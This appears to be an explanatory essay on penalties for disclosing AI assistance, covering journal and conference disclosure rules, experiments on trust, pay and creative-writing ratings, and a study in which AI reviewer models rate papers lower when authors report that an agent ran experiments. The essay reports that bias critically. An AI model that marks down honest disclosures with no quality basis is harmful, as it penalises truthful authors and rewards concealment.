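# When disclosing AI assistance penalizes honesty, and what disclosure rules should do

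## What it means to disclose AI assistance

Disclosing AI assistance means stating whether and how generative AI helped produce a piece of work. Scientific journals and conferences now commonly ask authors for such a statement, and some universities, courts, legislatures and publishing platforms have similar rules. The rules rest on the assumption that people will not suffer for answering honestly.

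Suppose two researchers submit equally good papers to the same conference. Both had an AI agent plan and run the experiments, and both checked every step. The first describes this in the paper, while the second mentions only some help with grammar. The reviewer finds no more fault with the first researcher's experiments than with the second's, but gives the first researcher a lower score for leaving the experiments to a machine.

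Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested a close version of this case with AI models as the reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, changed only the section on AI use, and had six models rate each version from 0 to 10. When the section said that an agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings than when it said that no AI was used. For one of the three, Gemini 4 Argon, ratings were 0.48 points lower on average when it was asked only for a rating. Statements about help with writing made no significant difference to any of the six models' ratings, and statements about help with code or research advice made none for the four models that saw them. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has varied only the statement for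 human reviewers of papers, so the human version of the case is still a supposition. Experiments in other settings, though, have found that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use.

### The terms

AI assistance means any use of generative AI in producing work that a person presents and answers for, from correcting grammar to doing the research. An AI-use statement is that person's own written account of whether and how they used AI. The computer scientist William Kretschmer opens his essay *On AI Disclosures* (2026) with a good example. The statement names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), lists the tasks it did, such as searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and says that a human did all of the writing.

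That last remark is a null declaration, a statement that the author used no AI, though here it covers only one task. Null declarations covering a whole paper seem to be rare in machine learning. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use sections of 160 ICLR submissions and found none. Partial ones are common. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that almost half of the statements in papers submitted to the previous year's ICLR listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. A null declaration is easy to write, and a reader can seldom check it. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that a journal might wonder why someone reporting important findings in awkward English had not used AI, so authors may fear a disadvantage whether they say they used it or not.

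The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, credit, rating or pay that a person suffers for disclosing AI use, compared with presenting the same work without disclosure. If AI-assisted papers have more errors and reviewers mark them down for those errors, the lower marks are not a disclosure penalty. The exposure penalty is the loss a person suffers when someone else reveals AI use that the person had not disclosed. The management researchers Schilke and Reimann, in an article about their own experiments on the University of Arizona's website, report that exposure appears to reduce trust even more than disclosure does. If so, anyone who has used AI must weigh a smaller, fairly likely loss from disclosure against a larger loss from exposure that may never happen.

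### Five choices in every disclosure rule

Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide who must report AI use, to whom, when, above what threshold, and with what consequences. Existing rules differ on all five points.

- Who reports: since 2023 the JAMA Network medical journals have put questions about AI use to peer reviewers as well as to authors, according to Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*.
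- To whom: the publisher Wiley takes the statement in a cover letter that only editors see, while the eight other organisations with disclosure rules that Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, compared want it in the paper itself.
- Above what threshold: under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must report AI help with translation or with proofs, but reporting that AI drafted parts of the paper is only recommended.
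- When: medical journals that follow ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, guidance from an international committee of medical editors, ask at submission, whereas one law professor's course template obliges students to save every prompt and response as they work.
- With what consequence: the writing platform Medium limits the distribution and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing, an example given in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026).

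Each choice changes the penalty for honesty. In the case of the first, many journals forbid reviewers to use AI at all. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that reviewers who used AI therefore cannot disclose it without admitting a breach, while those who did not use it cannot prove that. Requiring disclosure makes sense only where the rules permit at least some of the uses people would disclose.

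Who receives a disclosure determines who can penalize the author for it. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, proposes separating two duties that most journals combine. Authors would tell editors about every use of AI, but tell readers only about uses that could influence the scientific content. Authors who need help with English would then not have to reveal this in print. Readers would see less, though they could request the fuller account.

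Disclosure thresholds are harder to apply than they look. Li classes seven of the nine organisations with disclosure rules as having a blanket requirement, under which authors must report any AI use, however small. Yet three of those seven (ACM, Elsevier and Springer Nature) exempt grammar and spelling tools. An author who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for better English has to decide whether this was a grammar check or an edit, and two honest authors may well decide differently. A conditional threshold requires a different judgement. Authors at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, must decide whether the AI's role was important to their method.

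Disclosure rules mostly address the consequences of failing to disclose AI use. Under the ICMJE guidance, editors may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. The rules usually don't specify what happens to an author who does disclose. Of the ten organisations in Li's comparison, only Wiley states that using AI to prepare a manuscript is not grounds for rejection. This statement appears in Wiley's guidelines for authors, with no matching instruction to reviewers.

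### What a disclosure is for

People who favour disclosure rules often want them for different purposes, which call for different information. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give four reasons for disclosing the use of AI agents in research: it allows fair credit, helps others to understand, evaluate and reproduce the work, supports accountability if something goes wrong, and promotes trust. Teachers also want disclosure so that they can see what a student has learned.

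To judge reliability, a reader needs to know which results depended on AI and how closely a person checked them. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary disclosure was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.02 for generating synthetic data and 2.46 for finding relevant literature. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when a person did most of it and checked the AI closely.

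Credit is separate from reliability. If a computer has verified a proof, the proof is reliable whoever found it, and a reader who only wants to use the theorem can ignore the AI-use statement. A hiring committee still needs the statement, because it wants to know whether the candidate had the idea. Conversely, an author may deserve full credit for a hypothesis but have let a model clean the data badly.

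Reproducing the work takes much more detail. Ntampaka et al. (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, suggest recording the tool and its version, the purpose, and which outputs the author accepted or rejected. They add that documenting prompts and validation steps helps others see how the results were produced, and that researchers may also need to archive AI-generated code. Few published statements include this much detail. Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, used an automated search of 10,000 biology preprints and found that about 92% of those that named an AI tool gave no purpose for it in the nearby text. The search may have missed purposes stated a sentence or two later, but even a generous correction would leave most of these statements useless to someone trying to repeat the work. Disclosure was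 also not a good sign of openness in general, since the odds of disclosing AI use were only 1.11 times as high for preprints with a working link to their code as for those without one.

Establishing who is responsible, by contrast, takes one sentence, in which the authors accept that they answer for everything in the paper. It doesn't have to say what the AI did. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of researchers expected to see this sentence, but it appeared in only 23% of the statements at ICLR 2026 and 2% of those at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. A disclosure that meets readers' expectations may still not help them reproduce the work. Fewer than half of the respondents wanted authors to name the model, which is the first thing anyone reproducing the work would need.

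Mohapatra and Pruthi found one disclosure statement repeated word for word in 95 separate ICLR submissions. In it, the authors state that they used AI only to polish the language, not for the ideas or experiments, and accept full responsibility. The repetition doesn't weaken that acceptance, since each set of authors signed up to it. But the statement is almost worthless as information about any one paper. Although it may be true of all 95, a reader has no reason to think that the authors wrote it with their own work in mind.

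In teaching, the finished work matters less than what the student learned by doing it. Grace (2026), in *Why Are We Asking Law Students to Disclose AI Use?*, imagines a student who reports that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of an assignment. The instructor learns that AI was used, but not how the student checked the draft, what they changed, or whether they think it was a sensible way to work. Grace recommends that teachers assign and grade a reflection on those questions when AI is part of the lesson. When it is not, Grace recommends that they give a reason for requiring disclosure or drop the requirement. Grace adds that a policy meant to help students learn from each other's methods may look very different from one meant to preserve evidence of misconduct. Students will presumably write more freely if the purpose is to share methods.

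Whether a disclosure penalty is unfair also depends partly on the purposes of disclosure. Resnik and colleagues want researchers to list AI agents among their tools so that others can judge how far to trust the parts of a paper that relied on them. If readers use the information this way, some will trust some papers less. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer who has doubts should check the evidence, code and data, and that doubt alone should not lower the mark. They ask whether a reviewer should rate a paper lower because a master's student, rather than the principal investigator, collected the data. Their reply is persuasive for a reviewer who has the time and materials to check, but weaker for an ordinary reader who has neither and for whom the way a result was produced is real evidence about whether it will hold up.

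### Statements, labels and watermarks

An AI-use statement comes from the person who did the work. A label is a notice a platform or publisher attaches to content, such as a line under a video marking it as AI-generated. A watermark is a pattern the maker of an AI system builds into its output so that software can recognise it later. Metadata is a record of the content's origin stored in the same file.

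Statements, watermarks and labels differ in what they can convey. Only the person who did the work knows what they asked of the AI, what they threw away and what they checked, so readers can learn this only from that person's statement, provided it is honest. A watermark does not depend on the user's honesty, but at best it shows that a certain system produced certain words or pixels. If a researcher writes up original findings in rough English and has a model smooth every sentence, the whole text may carry a watermark, while a paper written by hand will carry none even if its central hypothesis came from a model. Labels fall in between, since a platform may base them on a detector, on metadata or on a box that the uploader ticked, and only the last depends on the uploader's honesty.

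The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on labels and marks. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the Act requires clear labelling in key cases, including deepfakes, from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code advises providers and deployers of generative systems. Journals and conferences rely mainly on statements from authors. Experimental findings about one do not automatically apply to the other, because a label usually consists of a few words about origin, while a statement can describe the tasks, the checks and the limits of what the AI did.

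### How the rules spread

The rules for disclosing AI use in research grew out of the question of whether an AI could be an author. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several scientific papers named it as a co-author, as Resnik and colleagues recount. In January 2023, Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, told Stokel-Walker (2023), in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, that the journals would not accept an AI as an author and that using its text without proper citation could count as plagiarism. That month, Nature and the other Springer Nature journals adopted two principles, which NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces. The first was that no language model could be credited as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. The second was that researchers who used one should document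 this in the methods or acknowledgements.

Those two places suggest different purposes for disclosure, since authors use a methods section to let others repeat the work and acknowledgements to thank those who helped. Later rule-makers mostly copied the duty to disclose without settling which purpose it served. The four main computer science societies had policies from early 2023. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none had changed its policy more than four times since, that all the changes were minor, and that no policy specified which details a statement should contain. By 2026, 35 of the 65 leading computer science conferences they examined had a disclosure policy. Medical editors added a section on AI to their shared recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026), and ICLR made an AI-use section compulsory for its 2027 conference. Grace notes that some law schools now present disclosure as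 practice for the statements that lawyers increasingly have to make to courts and clients.

The evidence has to show whether a duty to disclose leads people to report AI use honestly or penalizes those who do. Authors already declare much less AI use than actually occurs, and Leysen and colleagues point out that authors who expect a penalty learn to understate the AI's role. Whether understating benefits an author depends on how large the penalty for disclosing is, how likely the author is to be found out, and how much worse the consequences are then.

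## How much trust, credit and pay people lose by disclosing AI use

### Trust

Of these losses, researchers have studied the loss of trust most closely. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants rated how much they trusted a person or firm that had done a task, and only some were told that AI had been used. In all 13 experiments, trust was lower among those who were told.

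*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. According to Glessmer's (2025) notes on the paper, students in the grading experiment who read instead that a teaching assistant had done the grading trusted the professor more than those who read about AI, so the students were not simply objecting to a professor who delegated the grading.

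In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a spinning loading wheel. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group, 15% lower than the 2.81 in the other group. The averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.46), so the two groups still overlapped a great deal. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the uninformed group would be more trusting than a random member of the ChatGPT group about 63% of the time.

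Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even with gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so any credit evaluators gave for candour, or allowance they made for people following a rule, was too small to remove the penalty.

People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use, for example by running the work through an AI detector, than when they disclosed it themselves. This is presumably because the audience learns both that they used AI and that they had kept quiet about it. Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosing may be the better policy, though that depends on how likely exposure is.

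### Competence and pay

People expect others to think less of them for using AI at work, and they are right. In a conference poster, Reif (2024) described three experiments. In the first, 497 people predicted how others would see them for using either an AI tool or a "dashboard" at work. In the second, 1,203 people judged employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help, and they rated the AI users as less competent and less motivated. The third experiment, with 1,746 participants, tested hiring, and the result depended on how much the managers used AI themselves. The full paper, which Reif published with Larrick and Soll in 2025, covers four experiments and more than 4,400 people.

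*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 13 experiments with 4,956 participants, people paid workers less if the workers had used AI. An earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), describes 11 experiments in detail. In the first, 303 participants imagined running a small business that usually paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. Half read that a new designer had asked to use an AI system and that they, as the owner, had agreed. They offered $33 on average, while the other half, who read nothing about AI, offered $47. This effect (Cohen's d = 1.23) is far larger than the one in the warehouse experiment.

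Other versions of the scenario gave similar results. In one, participants read that they were happy with a freelancer's finished advertisement and that it matched the quality of their recent ones. They still gave a bonus of $15 if the freelancer had used AI, compared with $27 if the scenario didn't mention AI. When the worker's contract specified the bonus, the part of the cut that Kim and colleagues attributed to lower perceived credit shrank from about $27 to about $17.

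Two of the experiments used real workers and real money. Kim and colleagues first had 60 gig workers write a social media post promoting a fictional coffee maker, some with ChatGPT and some without. The researchers chose four posts of similar length and quality, then randomly labeled two as written with AI and two as written without it. They showed the posts to 140 people acting as managers, who divided a $1 bonus among the four writers. The two writers whose posts had the AI label received 35 cents between them, and the other two received 65 cents.

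In the second experiment, 505 managers each saw a single post, without a direct comparison, and chose a bonus of up to $5 for its writer. Managers who were told the writer had used AI gave $2.28 on average, while those told nothing about AI gave $3.27. The gap remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for separate judges' ratings of each post's effectiveness. The labels were unrelated to how the writers had actually worked, so some writers lost pay for AI use that never happened.

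### Creative writing

Readers of stories and poems reduce their ratings by less. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read and rated a short piece after being told that its author was an AI model, a person or, in some experiments, a person using AI. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports a Cohen's d of 0.24 and a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of that size, a reader who thinks a person wrote the piece alone rates it higher than a reader who thinks AI was used about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

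These readers were judging the text, which they had in front of them, and not the person behind it. That may be why the effect is smaller than the effects on trust and pay. It was also very hard to remove. The *Online Appendix* to the paper lists what Raj and colleagues tried:

- changing the writing, from third person to first, from prose to poetry, or from human characters to animals, aliens and robots
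- asking readers to judge coherence instead of artistry
- having them read an article about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities beforehand
- giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture
- describing the AI as a tool that a person had used

Occasionally a factor seemed to change the penalty, but the effect did not replicate. For example, giving the AI a human persona made the penalty worse in one experiment but had no significant effect in the next two.

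In one experiment, 1,572 participants read stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without help from AI. Saying that an AI model had written the story lowered its rated appeal by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had written it with an AI model lowered it by almost as much, 0.390 points. This result is the most troubling one for disclosure rules, because a novelist who honestly reports a small amount of help may lose as much as one who reports a great deal.

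### Paying to punish AI users

A low rating costs the rater nothing. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to hurt someone for using AI. They adapted a money-burning game, in which one player can pay to destroy another's earnings.

1. Workers counted emojis in five picture grids. They received £1 for taking part and a bonus of 20p for each correct answer. Some had no access to AI. Others could press a button to see the answer from Google's Gemini, which was right for all five grids.
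2. For some workers with the button, the experimenters recorded how many grids they had used it on. The rest reported the number themselves. All of them knew that later participants would see the figure.
3. A new group of 491 people, representative of the UK population, looked at the grids. Each received 40 tokens worth 1p apiece, which they could keep or spend. Every token they spent destroyed five tokens of a worker's 100-token bonus, so 20 tokens would wipe it out. Nobody gained from the destruction.
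4. Each of these observers made 13 decisions: one about a worker without AI, six about workers with an observed number of uses from zero to five, and six about workers who had reported a number from zero to five. The experimenters then carried out one decision, picked at random.

Every worker the observers judged had answered all five grids correctly. The average share of the bonus that observers destroyed was as follows.

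| Grids solved with AI | Use observed | Use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Workers who never had access to AI lost an average of 9.8% of their bonus, so some observers destroyed money regardless of AI use. Workers who relied wholly on AI lost about 36%, which puts the punishment for that reliance at about 26 percentage points. The median observer destroyed 20% of the bonus when the experimenters had seen the worker use AI for every grid, and nothing when the worker had used none. The average is higher than the median partly because a minority of observers destroyed most or all of the bonus.

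The top row of the table shows workers who said they had not used AI. They lost slightly more than workers whom the experimenters had seen not using it, and the difference was statistically significant in the model that compared the two groups. Niszczota and Grützner take this as a sign that observers suspected some of them of lying. The suspicion was mild, costing them under 2p on a £1 bonus, and they did not lose significantly more than workers without access to AI. Workers who reported using AI for everything lost 32p, slightly less than the 36p lost by those whom the experimenters had observed doing so.

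Niszczota and Grützner caution that counting emojis is a stylised task, and that people might react differently to AI help with writing or reasoning, where a person's own contribution is easier to see. They also note that workers in the self-report group had to state a number. Outside the laboratory, someone hiding AI use would more likely say nothing, and an explicit "zero" among several admissions may have looked unusually suspicious. Having no option to stay silent is realistic for a conference like ICLR, which makes every author fill in a section on AI use.

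### What causes the penalty

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the penalty. Schilke and Reimann say that AI use seems illegitimate, meaning that it departs from what people think is proper for the job. Kim and colleagues say that AI users seem to have put in less effort and shown less agency, meaning that they contributed less of the central idea. Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty mainly to the work seeming less authentic. Reif says that observers cannot tell how much of a good result came from the person, and so infer low competence and motivation.

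Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from mediation analysis. Researchers ask participants, for example, how authentic a story seems, then check whether differences in those answers statistically account for the differences in ratings. *The authenticity penalty* reports that disclosure lowered ratings by 0.327 points in the creative-writing experiments, and that perceived authenticity accounted for 0.292 of those points. The remaining 0.034 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

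Authenticity is one of several beliefs that could explain why disclosure lowers ratings. In one of the experiments in which Raj and colleagues measured many beliefs at once, perceived effort, emotional response, meaningfulness and humanness each accounted for the drop as well. In another, adjusting for perceived effort turned the effect of disclosure positive. Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity because it accounted for the drop every time they measured it, and because it still predicted ratings after they adjusted for the other beliefs. But a reader who dislikes a story for any reason may rate it low on authenticity, effort and meaning alike. The experiments randomly assigned only the disclosure, not the beliefs, so they don't establish which belief lowered the ratings.

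Schilke and Reimann acknowledge the same limit in their warehouse experiment. They propose that disclosure first makes the director's behaviour seem untypical, which then makes the director seem less committed and less authentic, but they measured all three beliefs without manipulating any of them. Their interviews are weaker support. They asked 130 people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and followed up with the 76 who objected. These 76 read that "moral legitimacy" means doing the right thing and being sincere, and then explained how the acquaintance had violated it. That definition probably helped steer their answers towards sincerity. The explanations also overlap. By "commitment" Schilke and Reimann largely mean effort and responsibility, so legitimacy includes effort and authenticity more than it competes with them as an explanation.

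Studies that control for one possible explanation provide better evidence. To test whether people penalize help of any kind, Kim and colleagues added a designer who worked with another human designer. Participants offered that designer $54, compared with $49 for one working alone and $35 for one using AI. Getting help was clearly not what lowered the pay, although the $54 may be inflated because some participants may have thought they were paying two people.

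Dislike of AI itself doesn't explain the results either. Glessmer quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted a human who used AI less than an AI system doing the same task alone. If people only doubted the software's accuracy, they should have trusted the system no more than the human.

Doubts about competence are unlikely to fully explain the punishment in the money-burning game. Observers knew that every worker had a perfect score. They might still have thought that the heavy AI users were poor at counting, but that is no reason to pay to destroy someone's bonus. A much more plausible motive is that they thought the worker had not earned it, which also fits the steady rise in punishment with each extra use of AI.

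The penalty seems to depend on which part of the work the AI did, as well as on how much effort the person made. In *Better Late Than Early*, a set of experiments with 5,272 participants, people judged creators as less creative if they used AI recommendations at the start of a project rather than at the end, even when the total AI contribution was the same. Participants also assumed that the early users had worked less hard, so the experiments don't fully separate the two causes. Still, Kim and colleagues found that workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay, which suggests that people care about who had the idea as well as who did the work.

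The main cause probably depends on what people are judging. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire found no reliable difference between people's ratings of work by a human-AI pair and work by two humans. But people judged the creators who had worked with AI more harshly, because they thought those creators had put in less effort. Raj and colleagues, who compared AI use with a single human author, found that people rated the work itself lower. On present evidence, effort better explains the lost pay and reputation, and authenticity better explains the lower ratings of stories and poems.

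### Whether the penalty is a reasonable inference

People who trust AI users less may be using relevant information. AI systems make mistakes and save effort, and someone who relies on them may be less capable without them. If the penalty reflects only these considerations, it is ordinary judgement rather than bias, and a rule that requires disclosure is working as intended.

Lower quality doesn't justify the penalty in several of the experiments. A false AI label doesn't make a prize-winning story or a post about a coffee maker any worse, and the emoji counters had all scored five out of five. But in most of the trust experiments, the evaluators could not check the work, just as ordinary readers of a research paper can't, and a student may reasonably want to know how a professor arrived at a grade. The penalty is harder to justify for the gentler wordings, since having AI proofread a text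 is hardly a reason to doubt its content. Perhaps evaluators didn't believe that AI had only proofread. Observers in the money-burning game punished a reported single use slightly more than a single use that the experimenters had observed, which suggests some disbelief of this kind.

The inference about effort is usually correct, so the dispute is about what the worker is being paid for. Kim and colleagues' designers estimated an hour for the job with or without AI, so the client was getting the same hour and, as far as anyone knew, the same advertisement. Offering $14 less makes sense if pay rewards personal skill and labour, but a client who pays for results has no obvious reason to do it. In another experiment, participants imagined that their employees had become slightly more productive. When no cause was given, 79% would have raised pay, but only 52% would have done so when the gain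 came mainly from AI tools the participants had provided. That seems closer to a fair division of credit than to prejudice. Burning money is harder to excuse, since the observer pays to do it and nobody is better off.

Trust and hiring also involve predictions about how someone will perform later, and most of the experiments cannot show whether those predictions are right. The managing director in the warehouse story is fictional, so there is no later conduct to compare with the ratings. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Workers ranked 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing how accurate the person had been in a first job and how much they had relied on AI. The rankers earned more if they correctly predicted who would get the most answers right in a second job. They still ranked people lower for relying on AI, even though they could see the accuracy figures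 and had themselves been judged for using it.

Even this reasoning could sometimes be sound. If two people were both right 80% of the time and one leaned on AI much more, the other probably has more skill of their own. That skill would matter much more if the next job offered less AI help than if both had the same tools again. Ignorance of AI does not explain the penalty well. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, a summary of Schilke and Reimann's research, reports that people fault others for using AI while using it themselves, and that frequent use did not reduce the effect on trust.

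The objection therefore explains part of the penalty. People may be right that an AI user worked less hard or has less skill, but they are mistaken when they rate the same text lower because its writer disclosed using AI.

### From imagined colleagues to real ones

In most of these experiments, people judged a stranger in a short written scenario. The money was often imaginary, but that does not seem to matter much. The cut was 30% both in Kim and colleagues' first scenario and in the real bonuses when each manager judged a single worker.

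The lack of any shared history is a bigger problem. Participants who read a scenario a few sentences long know little about a person besides their use of AI, while a supervisor of many years knows much more. Schilke and Reimann say their research concerns trust in first encounters and may not carry over to established relationships. Kim and colleagues did have some participants imagine a designer who had worked with them for four years, though this is a weak substitute for actually having worked with someone. The pay cut was about the same, $13 compared with $12 for a newcomer.

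The experiments also leave out the reasons people use AI. Kim and colleagues held quality constant to isolate the penalty, and they note that in practice AI can improve performance and reduce effort. A designer who is paid 30% less per advertisement but finishes twice as many earns more overall, if there are enough clients.

Some studies have looked at reactions closer to everyday decisions. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people read invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Because the comparison was with doctors who said they never used AI, rather than doctors who didn't mention it, part of the gap may be a reward for promising to avoid AI. Raj and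 colleagues let readers give up a 10-cent bonus for another piece by the same kind of author, and disclosure made no significant difference to their willingness to do so. However, disclosure also had no significant overall effect on the story's appeal in that experiment, so it is a poor test of whether ratings predict behaviour.

Evidence from workplaces is thinner but points the same way. McGuire's research included a multi-wave field survey as well as experiments, and creators who worked with AI again fared worse. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people are less inclined to help a colleague who works with AI, because they come to see that colleague as dependent on it. That would be a serious loss in any job where people rely on one another, and it would not show up in studies where people rate strangers.

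A long relationship might also make the penalty worse. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work, which he thinks stalled a promotion. This is one man's account, and he may be wrong about the promotion. But it describes how people who learn that someone uses AI can go on to discount work he did himself, which a single rating cannot measure.

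## When the penalty is larger, smaller or absent

In the creative-writing experiments, readers marked down stories written with AI as a tool almost as much as stories written entirely by AI. In most other settings, the size of the penalty depends on what the AI did. It can also depend on how the disclosure is worded, who makes it and who is judging.

### The AI's share of the work

The ICLR experiment by Leysen and colleagues, which used AI reviewers, graded AI use most finely. To set the levels, they sorted 159 real AI-use statements by AI's largest role in each paper. In 61 papers, AI had helped only with the text and with tasks such as finding literature. In 37, it had also helped with code, and in another 37, with the research itself, for example by giving feedback on the experimental design. In the remaining 24, AI had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments.

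Leysen and colleagues wrote one statement for each level, modelled on real ones, and added two extremes. The first, a null declaration, was the baseline. The second, a statement that AI had done everything from the ideas to the text, tested whether the section affected the ratings at all. Each reviewer gave two ratings to every version it received, which produced 23,652 reviews. Five of the reviewers were ordinary language models, which gave a rating either immediately or after writing a review. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which writes nothing and returns a probability for each possible rating.

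No reviewer's average rating changed by more than 0.13 points in response to statements about help with writing, code and research, and the confidence intervals exclude a drop of more than 0.21 points. There could still be a small penalty, but not one as large as some reviewers imposed at the higher levels. The next table shows the average change from the null declaration when the language models gave only a rating, and the change in the rating to which Jev gave the highest probability.

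| Reviewer | An agent planned and ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |

The drop for an agent working under the authors' review was significant for Jev, Sonnet and Argon, and the drop for an AI that did everything was significant for all six reviewers. The gap between these two penalties varied widely among reviewers. Argon took off nearly as much for the agent as for the AI working alone, whereas Flash barely lowered its rating for the agent but took off more than four points for the AI working alone. Most of the penalties shrank when the model wrote a review first, and Flash's fell from 4.12 to 0.51. Perhaps the statement affects the rating less once the model has described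 a paper's strengths and weaknesses, though the experiment did not test this.

The wording may account for some of these differences. Leysen and colleagues used one wording per level, and the AI-author statement was the only report of AI use in which the authors did not accept responsibility. The agent statement was also blunter than most real ones. Authors whose AI ran experiments usually write that it "assisted" or "helped", which could describe almost any share of the work. Jev's probability-weighted rating also varied with the agent's name, falling by 0.44 points when no name was given, 0.73 for ChatGPT, and a little over 0.3 for Claude or Gemini. Authors who name the model so that others can repeat their work may therefore receive lower ratings.

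People also react to how much the AI contributed. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged a commenter whose text carried one of four labels or none. Average trust was 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human", 2.93 for "AI" and 2.83 for no label. A commenter who disclosed some AI help was therefore trusted more than one who disclosed nothing, the reverse of the usual result. The arguments in the study were fallacious, so readers who saw no label may have judged them on their merits, while any mention of a human may have made readers more generous.

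Writers can lose some credit even when they use AI only for light editing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, found that readers attributed less of the authorship to writers who had used AI for editing than to writers who had not used AI. Disclosure also reduced the share of top-ranked pieces that contained AI-generated content.

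Research on consumers shows a similar gradient. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a modest average aversion to AI (Cohen's d = −0.21). In the tables behind the analysis, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, the effect is −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These consumers were responding to AI systems, not to people who had used them, so the result supports the gradient only by analogy.

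### From a lower rating to a rejection

Losing half a point on a rating matters to an author only if it changes the decision. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top-rated 27.4% get in, matching ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate.

1. Every paper carries the null declaration, and one review of each decides the ranking. Of 150 papers, 41 get in.
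2. One accepted paper now discloses that an agent planned and ran the experiments. Its rating under that statement replaces its old one, while all the other papers keep theirs.
3. If the paper falls below the best rejected paper, it loses its place. The simulation repeats this for each accepted paper.
4. Some papers would lose their place in any second review, because the reviewers are inconsistent. The simulation therefore also re-judges each accepted paper on its other review under the null declaration, and subtracts the share rejected that way.

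After this subtraction, disclosing the agent caused Jev to reject 13% of the accepted papers, Argon 16% and Sonnet 18%, when the two language models gave only a rating. Sonnet rejected about as many papers as Argon, although its average penalty was less than half as large. With only six possible ratings, most papers keep the same rating, and the number rejected depends on how many of the papers whose ratings drop were near the acceptance boundary.

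Finer ratings can make a small penalty far more harmful. Leysen and colleagues repeated the exercise with Jev's probability-weighted average, which took 111 different values across the papers. Many accepted papers then sat just above the boundary, and disclosure pushed out 77% of them, on top of the rejections caused by re-reviewing alone. Real conferences use several reviewers and an area chair, so these figures are not forecasts for ICLR, but they show that a conference cannot judge the harm from the average penalty alone.

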